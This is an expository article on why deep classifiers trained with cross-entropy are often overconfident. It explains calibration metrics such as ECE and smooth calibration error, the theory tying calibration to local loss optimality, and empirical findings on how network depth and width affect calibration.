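# Miscalibration of deep neural networks trained with cross-entropy

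## Confidence, calibration and how calibration error is measured

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each possible class for every input. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. Many deep networks trained in the standard way, by minimizing cross-entropy loss, are poorly calibrated, and usually the probabilities they give their predictions are too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 32-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The network picked the right class for 72% of 10,000 test images, but the probability it gave to its pick averaged 87%, according to Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization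 for Over-confidence*.

The gap is puzzling, because in expectation only the true probabilities minimize cross-entropy. Stating the puzzle exactly takes a handful of definitions.

### From logits to a loss

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes puts out $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

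$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, $\hat p = \max_k p_k$, is its confidence. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Doubling all three logits doesn't change the predicted class but raises the confidence to 0.98. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence also depends on how far apart the logits are, so a network can be accurate and still be miscalibrated.

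Cross-entropy, also known as the negative log-likelihood or NLL, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y_i$ of each input $x_i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss for the prediction above is 0.17 if the first class is the true one and 3.17 if the third is. The loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero.

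Cross-entropy is suitable for probabilities because it is strictly proper. Let the true class follow a distribution $q$, let the network predict $p$, and write $\ell(p,q)$ for the expected loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss as proper if $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for all $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted vector and a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, is also strictly proper. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected cross-entropy is 0.611 if the network predicts 0.7, 0.765 if it predicts 0.9, and 0.693 if it predicts 0.5. The absolute error $|y-p|$, where $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, is not proper, because predicting 1 minimizes its expected value for the same event.

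### Two strengths of calibration

Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $\hat P$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class. Calibration for the top class requires

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

The network is overconfident at level $p$ if the left side is smaller than $p$, for example if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 are correct. It is underconfident if the left side is larger. The same network can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

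Calibration for the whole probability vector asks much more. Among all inputs that receive the same vector $p$, every class must occur as often as the vector implies:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } p.$$

Suppose a network assigns every photograph in a set probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the set turns out to hold 60% cats, 10% dogs and 30% foxes. The top-class probability is perfectly calibrated, but the other two are each off by 0.2. Class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of each class separately, is an intermediate condition between top-class and full calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points to constructed examples in which a classifier meets one of the weaker conditions but is not fully calibrated. *Reassessing How to Compare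 and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves that, for a broad family of error measures, the top-class error is a lower bound on the full error.

Most researchers measure calibration only for the top class because measuring it for the full output vector is impractical. With 100 classes, almost no two images receive the same vector, and estimating class frequencies across a 99-dimensional space would take far more data than anyone has.

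All these conditions concern averages over inputs with the same prediction, so none of them requires the probability to be right for each single input. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two rain forecasters can both be calibrated even if one gives tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each averages over a different set of days. Calibration does make a forecast safe to use. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so the best rule for someone who knows the true probability is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the same rule applied to the forecast is also best for someone who knows only the forecast, but this isn't guaranteed if the forecast is miscalibrated.

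### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Test sets are finite and confidence is continuous, so we cannot measure how often predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8137 are correct. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence instead. Guo and colleagues divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins and computed, for each bin $B_m$, the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$.

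A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated network follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Some diagrams for two-class problems show the probability of class 1 on the horizontal axis instead of confidence. In these diagrams, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, an underconfident model traces an S, because events assigned a probability of 0.3 happen less often than that and events assigned 0.7 happen more often. A reliability diagram also doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap at 0.4 may come from only a few images. Guo and colleagues therefore drew a histogram of confidences above each diagram.

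The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. Here that equals the difference between average confidence (0.83) and overall accuracy (0.75), because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. The Wide ResNet shows the same pattern, with an ECE of 15.0%, an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

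### What can go wrong with the ECE

If 28 of the 40 less confident predictions were correct instead, that bin would be underconfident by 0.05, but the ECE would still be 0.08 because the formula uses absolute differences. Merging the two bins would then lower the ECE to 0.04 without changing any prediction, because the overconfidence in one group and the underconfidence in the other would partly cancel. Such cancellation within a bin is common in practice, according to *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting these diagrams interactively.

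Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but introduce a different error. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 13 predictions at confidence 0.8, their accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.09 on average through chance alone. Because the ECE takes absolute values, these deviations add up across bins instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with a realistic spread of confidences a million times, using 15 bins and 200 predictions in each run. The ECE was systematically and substantially above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width.

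Binning pushes the estimate down and small samples push it up, so the net bias depends on the network being tested. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the upward bias is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of image networks, changing only the number of bins could make the more accurate members look either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones. For that reason, a difference of about one percentage point between networks of unequal accuracy is suspect, though a gap of 15 points on 10,000 images is not.

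No estimator removes the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a limit for two-class problems and the squared version of the error. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then for every estimator there are data distributions on which its expected value differs from the true error by $c(1-c)/2$ or an amount arbitrarily close to it. Around $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, and a larger sample does not reduce it. This happens when the true frequency changes sharply between neighbouring predictions. If it changes gradually, good estimates are possible without bins. Chatterjee and Barber's method sorts the predictions by size, multiplies each prediction's residual (outcome minus probability) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Since neighbours have nearly the same probability and independent outcomes,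 the noise averages out. In expectation the result never exceeds the true squared error.

Both the exact ECE and its binned estimates can also change sharply when a model's predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, $a$, whose label is always 0, and $b$, whose label is always 1. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives $0.5 - \varepsilon$ for $a$ and $0.5 + \varepsilon$ for $b$, for some tiny positive $\varepsilon$, the two predictions are distinct and each is wrong by $0.5 - \varepsilon$, so the ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5. The binned estimate stays at 0 if the number of bins is odd, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, but rises to $0.5 - \varepsilon$ if the number is even, because a bin boundary separates them.

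The smooth calibration error does not jump in this way. For a two-class model $f$ that outputs the probability of label 1, it is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\bigr]\bigr|,$$

where $w$ ranges over functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ whose slope never exceeds 1. Each $w$ is a way of weighting predictions in search of a systematic error. Admitting every function with values in $[-1,1]$, however steep, gives back the ECE, and in the example the worst of them switches from $-1$ to $+1$ at exactly 0.5. The limit on the slope rules that function out, and the smooth error of the perturbed model is at most $\varepsilon(0.5-\varepsilon)$. The measure also has a plain meaning. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) takes as its standard the average distance between a model's predictions and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model,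 and the smooth error bounds this distance, $\mathrm{dCE}$, from both sides: $\mathrm{smCE} \le \mathrm{dCE} \le 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$. Theorems about what loss minimization guarantees use the smooth error for this reason.

The jump in binned ECE seems to matter little for trained image networks. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared the binned ECE of pretrained classifiers with a version that adds smoothing noise to the logits and so cannot jump. The two tracked each other closely. Most published measurements use binned ECE, and they remain usable for large effects.

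The more serious limitation is that a model can have a low ECE without being useful. Always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between inputs. A good classifier can also reach a low ECE with uninformative confidences. Chidambaram and Ge took a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, that was 85% accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They kept its predicted classes and replaced every confidence with one constant, its accuracy on separate images. The ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, with accuracy unchanged, but the cross-entropy rose from 0.65 to 1.45. They had spread the remaining 15% of probability evenly over the other 999 classes, so each misclassified image now had a loss of about 8.8. The top-class ECE does not depend on those other probabilities. The constant confidence also removed the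 distinction between easy and hard images.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Cross-entropy registered what the ECE missed because it contains calibration error as one of two parts. Collect all inputs that receive the same probability vector $p$, and let $c$ be the true class frequencies among them. Their expected loss is $-\sum_k c_k \log p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c_k \log c_k$ splits this in two, and averaging over all predictions gives

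$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f_Y(X)\bigr]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k C_k \log \frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\Bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k C_k \log C_k\Bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

where $C$ stands for the true class frequencies given the prediction $f(X)$. The calibration term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the predictions match the frequencies. The refinement term is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the class once the prediction is known. It covers both genuine randomness in the labels and the network's failure to separate inputs that differ. Every proper loss splits in the same way, with its own divergence and its own entropy.

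The 100 predictions from before, with 51 of 60 and 24 of 40 correct, show the two parts at work. Let there be only two classes, with the same hit rates whichever one the network picks, and compare the network with a model that makes the same picks but always reports a confidence of 0.75:

| Confidence | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 inputs, 0.65 for 40 | 0.567 | 0.044 | 0.523 |
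| 0.75 for all inputs | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |

The constant has a slightly lower loss, because the network's overconfidence raises its loss by more than its sorting of inputs lowers it. But the overconfidence is easy to correct. Changing the network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 and from 0.65 to 0.60 removes the calibration error and lowers the loss to 0.523. No change to the constant's value can lower its loss that far.

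In the general form given by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, the calibration error is the amount by which the best possible relabelling of a model's outputs would lower its loss, and the refinement error is the loss that remains. Calibration can then be measured by fitting a relabelling function and checking how much it lowers the loss on data not used for the fit. An imperfect function lowers the loss by less than the best one would, so on average the estimate can be too low but not too high. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from proper losses to the absolute gaps that the ECE averages, for any number of classes and without bins. On test problems with a known answer, it clearly outperformed the other estimators for more than two classes.

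Guo and colleagues' results give a rough version of this estimate for the Wide ResNet. Its test cross-entropy was 1.34. Dividing all its logits by a single number, fitted on separate images, lowered that to 1.06 without changing any predicted class. So at least 0.28 of the original loss, about a fifth, was calibration error.

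## What minimizing a strictly proper loss guarantees

After the Wide ResNet was trained with cross-entropy, dividing its logits by a single number could still lower its test loss by 0.28. In an idealized setting, once a strictly proper loss has been minimized, rescaling the logits this way could not lower the loss any further.

Let $q(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an input $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. The population loss is the expected loss over the data distribution, which is the average of $\ell(f(x), q(x))$ over inputs. For a strictly proper loss, $\ell(f(x), q(x))$ is smallest only when $f(x) = q(x)$. So if the model class, the set of functions the model's parameters can produce, contains $q$, then any minimizer of the population loss equals $q$, except perhaps on a set of inputs with total probability zero. And $q$ is calibrated for the whole probability vector,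 because among inputs with $q(x) = p$, each class $k$ occurs with frequency $p_k$.

This is stronger than calibration, since the prediction is right for every input. A model whose loss is close to the minimum is also nearly calibrated. In a two-class problem with squared loss $(y - f(x))^2$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of label 1, the excess over the minimum loss is the average of $(f(x) - q(x))^2$. A model whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum therefore has an exact ECE of at most 0.01.

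The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and all of them fail in practice:

- **The model class contains the true probabilities.** A network of fixed size can compute only some functions, and the truth is unlikely to be among them.
- **Data are unlimited.** Training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of examples, which can differ greatly from the population loss.
- **Optimization reaches the minimum.** Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in small steps on random batches of data, usually ends near a local minimum at best.

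### A calibrated model that loss minimization passes over

Failure of the first assumption is enough to break calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, a two-class model with one weight per input feature. For a single feature $x$ it predicts $f(x) = \sigma(a + bx)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, the two-class form of softmax. In the paper's example, the two labels are equally common. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs with label 1 evenly between −1 and 3.

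By symmetry the best intercept $a$ is 0, and solving numerically for the slope gives $b \approx 1.45$. The resulting predictions differ from the truth almost everywhere:

| Input $x$ | Share of inputs | True probability of label 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

In the overlap, confidence averages 67% and accuracy is 50%. Outside it, confidence averages 93% and every prediction is correct. The model is overconfident on one half of the inputs and underconfident on the other, with an ECE of about 0.12. More data or a better optimizer would not help, because the model already attains the global minimum of the population loss within its class.

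The class does contain a calibrated model. Setting $a = b = 0$ gives the constant prediction 0.5, which matches the base rate. Its cross-entropy is 0.693, all of it refinement error. The fitted, miscalibrated model has a cross-entropy of 0.424, made up of a calibration error of about 0.08 and a refinement error of 0.347. The true probabilities have a cross-entropy of 0.347. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favors the miscalibrated model over the constant, because the reduction in refinement error is much larger than the calibration error it adds.

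The remaining miscalibration goes uncorrected because the model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. At the minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to both are zero, which means that the errors $y - f(x)$ and the products $x\,(y - f(x))$ each average to zero. Calibration requires the errors to average to zero separately at every value of the prediction. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, nevertheless described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimizes cross-entropy directly.

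### Calibration as a kind of local optimality

Anyone who knew the table could improve the fitted model's predictions without looking at $x$. Replacing every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1, and every output in between with 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.424 to 0.347. Logistic regression cannot make this change because its logit is a straight line in $x$.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that miscalibration always leaves such an opening. A relabelling is a function $\kappa$ that replaces each output $v$ by $\kappa(v)$, the same way for all inputs that receive $v$. Their claim is that, for any strictly proper loss, a two-class predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling lowers its expected loss:

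$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\kappa(f(X)), Y)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \kappa: [0,1] \to [0,1].$$

The proof takes one step in each direction.

1. Suppose $f$ is calibrated. Among the inputs that receive the prediction $v$, label 1 has frequency $v$. Since the loss is proper, no other number gives these inputs a lower expected loss than $v$ does. This holds for each $v$, so it holds on average.
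2. Suppose $f$ is not calibrated. Let $c(v)$ be the frequency of label 1 among the inputs that receive $v$, and choose the relabelling $\kappa(v) = c(v)$. Wherever $c(v) = v$, nothing changes. Wherever $c(v) \ne v$, strict propriety makes the loss fall. Those values of $v$ have positive probability together, so the average loss falls too.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with showing in 1998 that relabelling cannot improve the squared loss of a calibrated forecast. Berta and colleagues define calibration error as the loss that the best relabelling removes. This definition extends the result to any number of classes and measures how miscalibrated a forecast is.

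The result is useful because it requires so little. It compares $f$ only with relabelled versions of itself, so a model can pass the test while its loss is far above the minimum, as the constant 0.5 does. The model class also doesn't need to contain the true probabilities. For example, a decision tree sorts inputs into leaves and gives each leaf one probability. Relabelling the tree's outputs changes only these probabilities, so the result is another tree of the same shape. If training on the population loss has set the probabilities optimally, the tree is calibrated, however crudely it sorts the inputs.

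### From perfect to approximate calibration

A neural network cannot implement every relabelling, least of all one that jumps between neighbouring outputs, and no trained network is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict the relabellings to gentle ones. Write $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$ and require that the shift $\eta$ never has a slope steeper than 1 and that $\kappa(v)$ stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap, $\mathrm{pGap}(f)$, is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a relabelling can achieve. It bounds the smooth calibration error from both sides:

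$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

Both bounds come from expanding a square. Adding a shift $\eta$ to the predictions reduces the expected squared loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f(X))^2\bigr].$$

The first expectation is at most $\mathrm{smCE}(f)$ by definition, and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take any weighting $w$ from the definition of the smooth error, let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,w(f(X))]$, and shift the predictions by $\beta w$. Since $w^2 \le 1$, the loss falls by at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2$. Clipping any predictions outside $[0,1]$ to the nearest endpoint lowers the loss further. The $w$ that maximizes $\beta$ gives $\beta^2 = \mathrm{smCE}(f)^2$.

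Neither bound can be tightened by a better constant. If every label is a fair coin flip and the model always predicts $0.5 + \varepsilon$, the smooth error is $\varepsilon$ and the gap is exactly $\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound. For the pair of inputs from the discussion of the ECE, whose labels are 0 and 1 with certainty and whose predictions are $0.5 - \varepsilon$ and $0.5 + \varepsilon$, the smooth error is $\varepsilon/2 - \varepsilon^2$ and the gap is $\varepsilon - 3\varepsilon^2$, almost twice as large when $\varepsilon$ is small. The upper bound would fail without the limit on the slope, because an unrestricted relabelling could send the two predictions to 0 and 1 and remove the whole loss of about 0.25.

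The lower bound squares the smooth calibration error, which weakens the guarantee. If no gentle relabelling can lower the squared loss by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error can still be as large as 0.1.

### What changes for cross-entropy

The upper bound fails if cross-entropy replaces squared loss in this definition, because cross-entropy is unbounded. For example, a model might predict $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$ for two equally common inputs whose true probabilities of label 1 are 0.1 and 0.9. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the loss that relabelling can remove grows without limit. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the model's cross-entropy is 1.38, compared with 0.325 for the true probabilities.

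The remedy is to relabel logits instead of probabilities. A two-class network computes one logit $t$ and predicts $\sigma(t)$, and its cross-entropy in terms of the logit is $\ln(1 + e^t) - yt$. The allowed relabellings now add a shift to $t$ whose slope is at most 1 and whose size is at most 4. The matching calibration error weights the residuals $Y - f(X)$ by functions of the logit with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1/4, the steepest slope of the sigmoid. With these changes, Błasiok and colleagues obtain

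$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}_{\text{logit}} \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}, \qquad \mathrm{smCE} \le \mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}.$$

So if no allowed shift lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.02, the smooth error is at most 0.1. Conversely, if an allowed shift lowers it by 0.02, the logit-based error is at least 0.005. It is also natural to apply the shift to the logits, since extra layers in a network go before the final sigmoid. Temperature scaling acts on the logits too. The theorem covers only two classes, and an extension to more was expected but not proved.

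### Why a deep network might be locally optimal

This replaces the original question with an easier one, whether training leaves any loss that a simple remapping of the network's predictions could remove. Some theorems, and some guesses about how training behaves, suggest that for deep networks it might not.

One theorem covers regularized risk minimization. Here the learner minimizes the population squared loss plus a penalty $\lambda\mu(f)$, where $\mu$ measures complexity, for example by the number of layers. The theorem assumes that relabelling a model always gives another model in the class and raises $\mu$ by at most 1, so the penalty rises by at most $\lambda$. If some gentle relabelling of the minimizer lowered the loss by more than $\lambda$, the relabelled model would have a lower penalized loss than the minimizer, which is impossible. So the post-processing gap is at most $\lambda$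 and the smooth error at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Networks of variable depth plausibly meet the relabelling condition, but logistic regression does not.

The same argument works on training data. For squared loss with the penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$, *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) bounds the smooth error on the training set by $\sqrt{\lambda + e}$, where $e$ is the amount by which the optimizer missed the minimum. The bound on the population error adds terms for the richness of the model class and the size of the sample. The paper also examines whether the closure condition holds for kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples. It held for one common kernel with a single input feature and failed for the same kernel with more. Where it fails, the paper still proves a bound, but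 it shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size instead of the square root.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about network size that needs no penalty. Suppose a function computable by a network with $k$ nodes detects a systematic error of size $\beta$ in the predictions of the best network with $n$ nodes. Then $k + 2$ extra nodes are enough to correct the error and lower the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. The best achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount as networks grow. Therefore, for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes $n$, the remaining error that such functions can detect is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $k = 98$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 10,000 exceptional sizes, and at all others no 98-node network can detect an error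 above 0.1. The result covers errors within subgroups of inputs as well as ordinary miscalibration. It applies only to the best network of a given size, which SGD may not find.

At that point the proofs stop. To get from these theorems to real training, Błasiok and colleagues (2023), in the paper on proper losses, offer three conjectures:

- SGD may behave as if it were minimizing a loss with a complexity penalty. If so, and if relabelling raises that unknown penalty only slightly, the first theorem applies.
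- Engineers who could have lowered the test loss noticeably by adding a layer would have done so. This presumes that they can train the enlarged network well enough to collect the gain.
- Moving from $f$ to a relabelled $f$ may be an easy update for SGD in a deep network, so that training would already have made it. The paper itself describes this idea as speculative.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base their account of calibration in language models on this theory. Like the earlier work, they prove that calibration and local optimality are equivalent in their setting, but assume that training on very large data sets captures every easily learned improvement. They cite the network-size theorem as partial support for this assumption, along with their own experiments.

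### Training loss and population loss

Calibration and local optimality are equivalent when both are measured on the same distribution. Even if SGD reaches a point where no remapping of the network's predicted probabilities would lower the training loss, this guarantees calibration only on the training examples. Calibration on new data requires local optimality for the population loss.

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, show that the population error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. If training passes only once over a huge data set, each batch is new to the network, so the training and population losses are nearly equal. They can differ greatly when a large network is trained for many passes over a small data set. For example, Morosini, Gjika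 and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10, the 10-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. With one optimizer, the ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose label 1 has probability 0.7 for every input, and a network memorizes its training set, giving probability 1 to whichever label it saw with each input. Its training loss is zero, so no relabelling can lower it, and it is perfectly calibrated on the training set. If the same inputs received freshly drawn labels, the network would be right 58% of the time with 100% confidence, and its cross-entropy would be infinite. Relabelling every output to 0.7 would lower that loss to 0.611, but it would raise the training loss from 0 to about 0.611, so minimizing the training loss rules out that relabelling.

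## The 2017 finding and the design factors it blamed

Early measurements of real networks showed nothing like that extreme example. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning algorithms on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, two medical data sets and a problem from the Stanford Linear Accelerator. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and tried many settings for each algorithm, including neural networks of many sizes. The networks' reliability diagrams closely followed the diagonal. Recalibrating the networks on 1,000 further cases helped a little on one problem but made their probabilities slightly worse on average. Boosted decision trees and support vector machines, both popular alternatives at the time, did need recalibration because their probabilities stayed too far from 0 and 1.

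Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana pointed out that a network with a single sigmoid output is a linear classifier on the features its hidden units compute, with a sigmoid on top that calibrates the result. Logistic regression has the same form, and it also did well on their eight problems. But this form does not guarantee calibration, as the example with two overlapping classes showed. For each problem, their diagrams show only the best-calibrated network they trained, so the 2005 result establishes that at least one network per problem was well calibrated, but not how many of the others were overconfident.

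### The measurements

Guo and colleagues measured networks whose designers had tuned them for accuracy. They used six image data sets and four collections of text, and mostly followed the training settings that the designers had published. Many of the image networks were ResNets. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with added skip connections that carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. Skip connections make it possible to train networks with a hundred layers or more. For comparison they also trained LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from the 1990s. These are some of the ECEs before any recalibration, all with 15 bins:

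| Data set | Classes | Training examples | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45,000 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45,000 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45,000 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45,000 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45,000 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 3.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45,000 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% |
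| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.3 million | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 598,388 | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% |
| Movie reviews | 2 | 6,920 | TreeLSTM | 6.63% |
| Reuters news | 8 | 4,388 | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% |

The results on CIFAR-100 made the paper famous. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. The other results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's ECE was only 1.6 percentage points above LeNet's, and the 40-layer DenseNet, in which layers feed directly into many later ones, had about the same ECE as LeNet. The ImageNet network was deeper than the CIFAR-100 ResNet but had a third of its ECE. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern either. The movie-review task has two classes, like the problems studied in 2005, but the network trained on it was clearly miscalibrated.

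Part of the variation comes from accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so its ECE can't exceed its error rate. The SVHN network misclassified only 1.98% of the test images and the Reuters network 2.97% of the test articles, which left little room for overconfidence. Guo and colleagues noted this and called the ratio of ECE to error comparable to that on other data sets. But the ratio was 0.22 for SVHN and 0.29 for Reuters, against about 0.54 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, so low error explains only part of the good calibration. It can't explain why LeNet was better calibrated than the ResNet on CIFAR-100, because LeNet made more errors and so had more room for overconfidence.

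Guo and colleagues then varied four features of network design that had changed in preceding years: depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay. They wrote that they "cannot claim causality", but they found that miscalibration was closely related to greater capacity (the range of functions a network can fit) and to a lack of regularization (anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely).

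### Depth and width

Both capacity experiments used ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues varied depth with 64 filters per layer, and varied width, the number of filters per layer, with 14 layers. Larger networks tended to classify better, but ECE rose substantially with both depth and width. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the cross-entropy by raising its confidence in them. A network with more capacity reaches a lower training loss, so it becomes more confident on average, including on test images. If this is right, size affects calibration only by changing how closely the network fits the training data, so widening a network that already fits the data easily should have a smaller effect.

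Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of size on a much larger scale in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. They evaluated 39,234 convolutional designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 (a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images), for a total of 117,702 networks. Of the designs, 32,768 share a layout and differ only in their five layer widths, each between 8 and 64 filters. Widening all five from 8 to 64 had a modest effect on CIFAR-10 but raised the ECE on ImageNet16-120 from 3% to 8%. When they grouped the designs by total number of filters, calibration on CIFAR-10 first got worse with size and then improved, while on ImageNet16-120 it got worse.

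Width does affect calibration, but the effect depends on the data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, so the total number doesn't explain the difference, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class and is much harder. A design's calibration on one data set is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Tao and colleagues ranked by ECE the 6,466 designs that differ in how their layers are wired. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with the ranking on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative.

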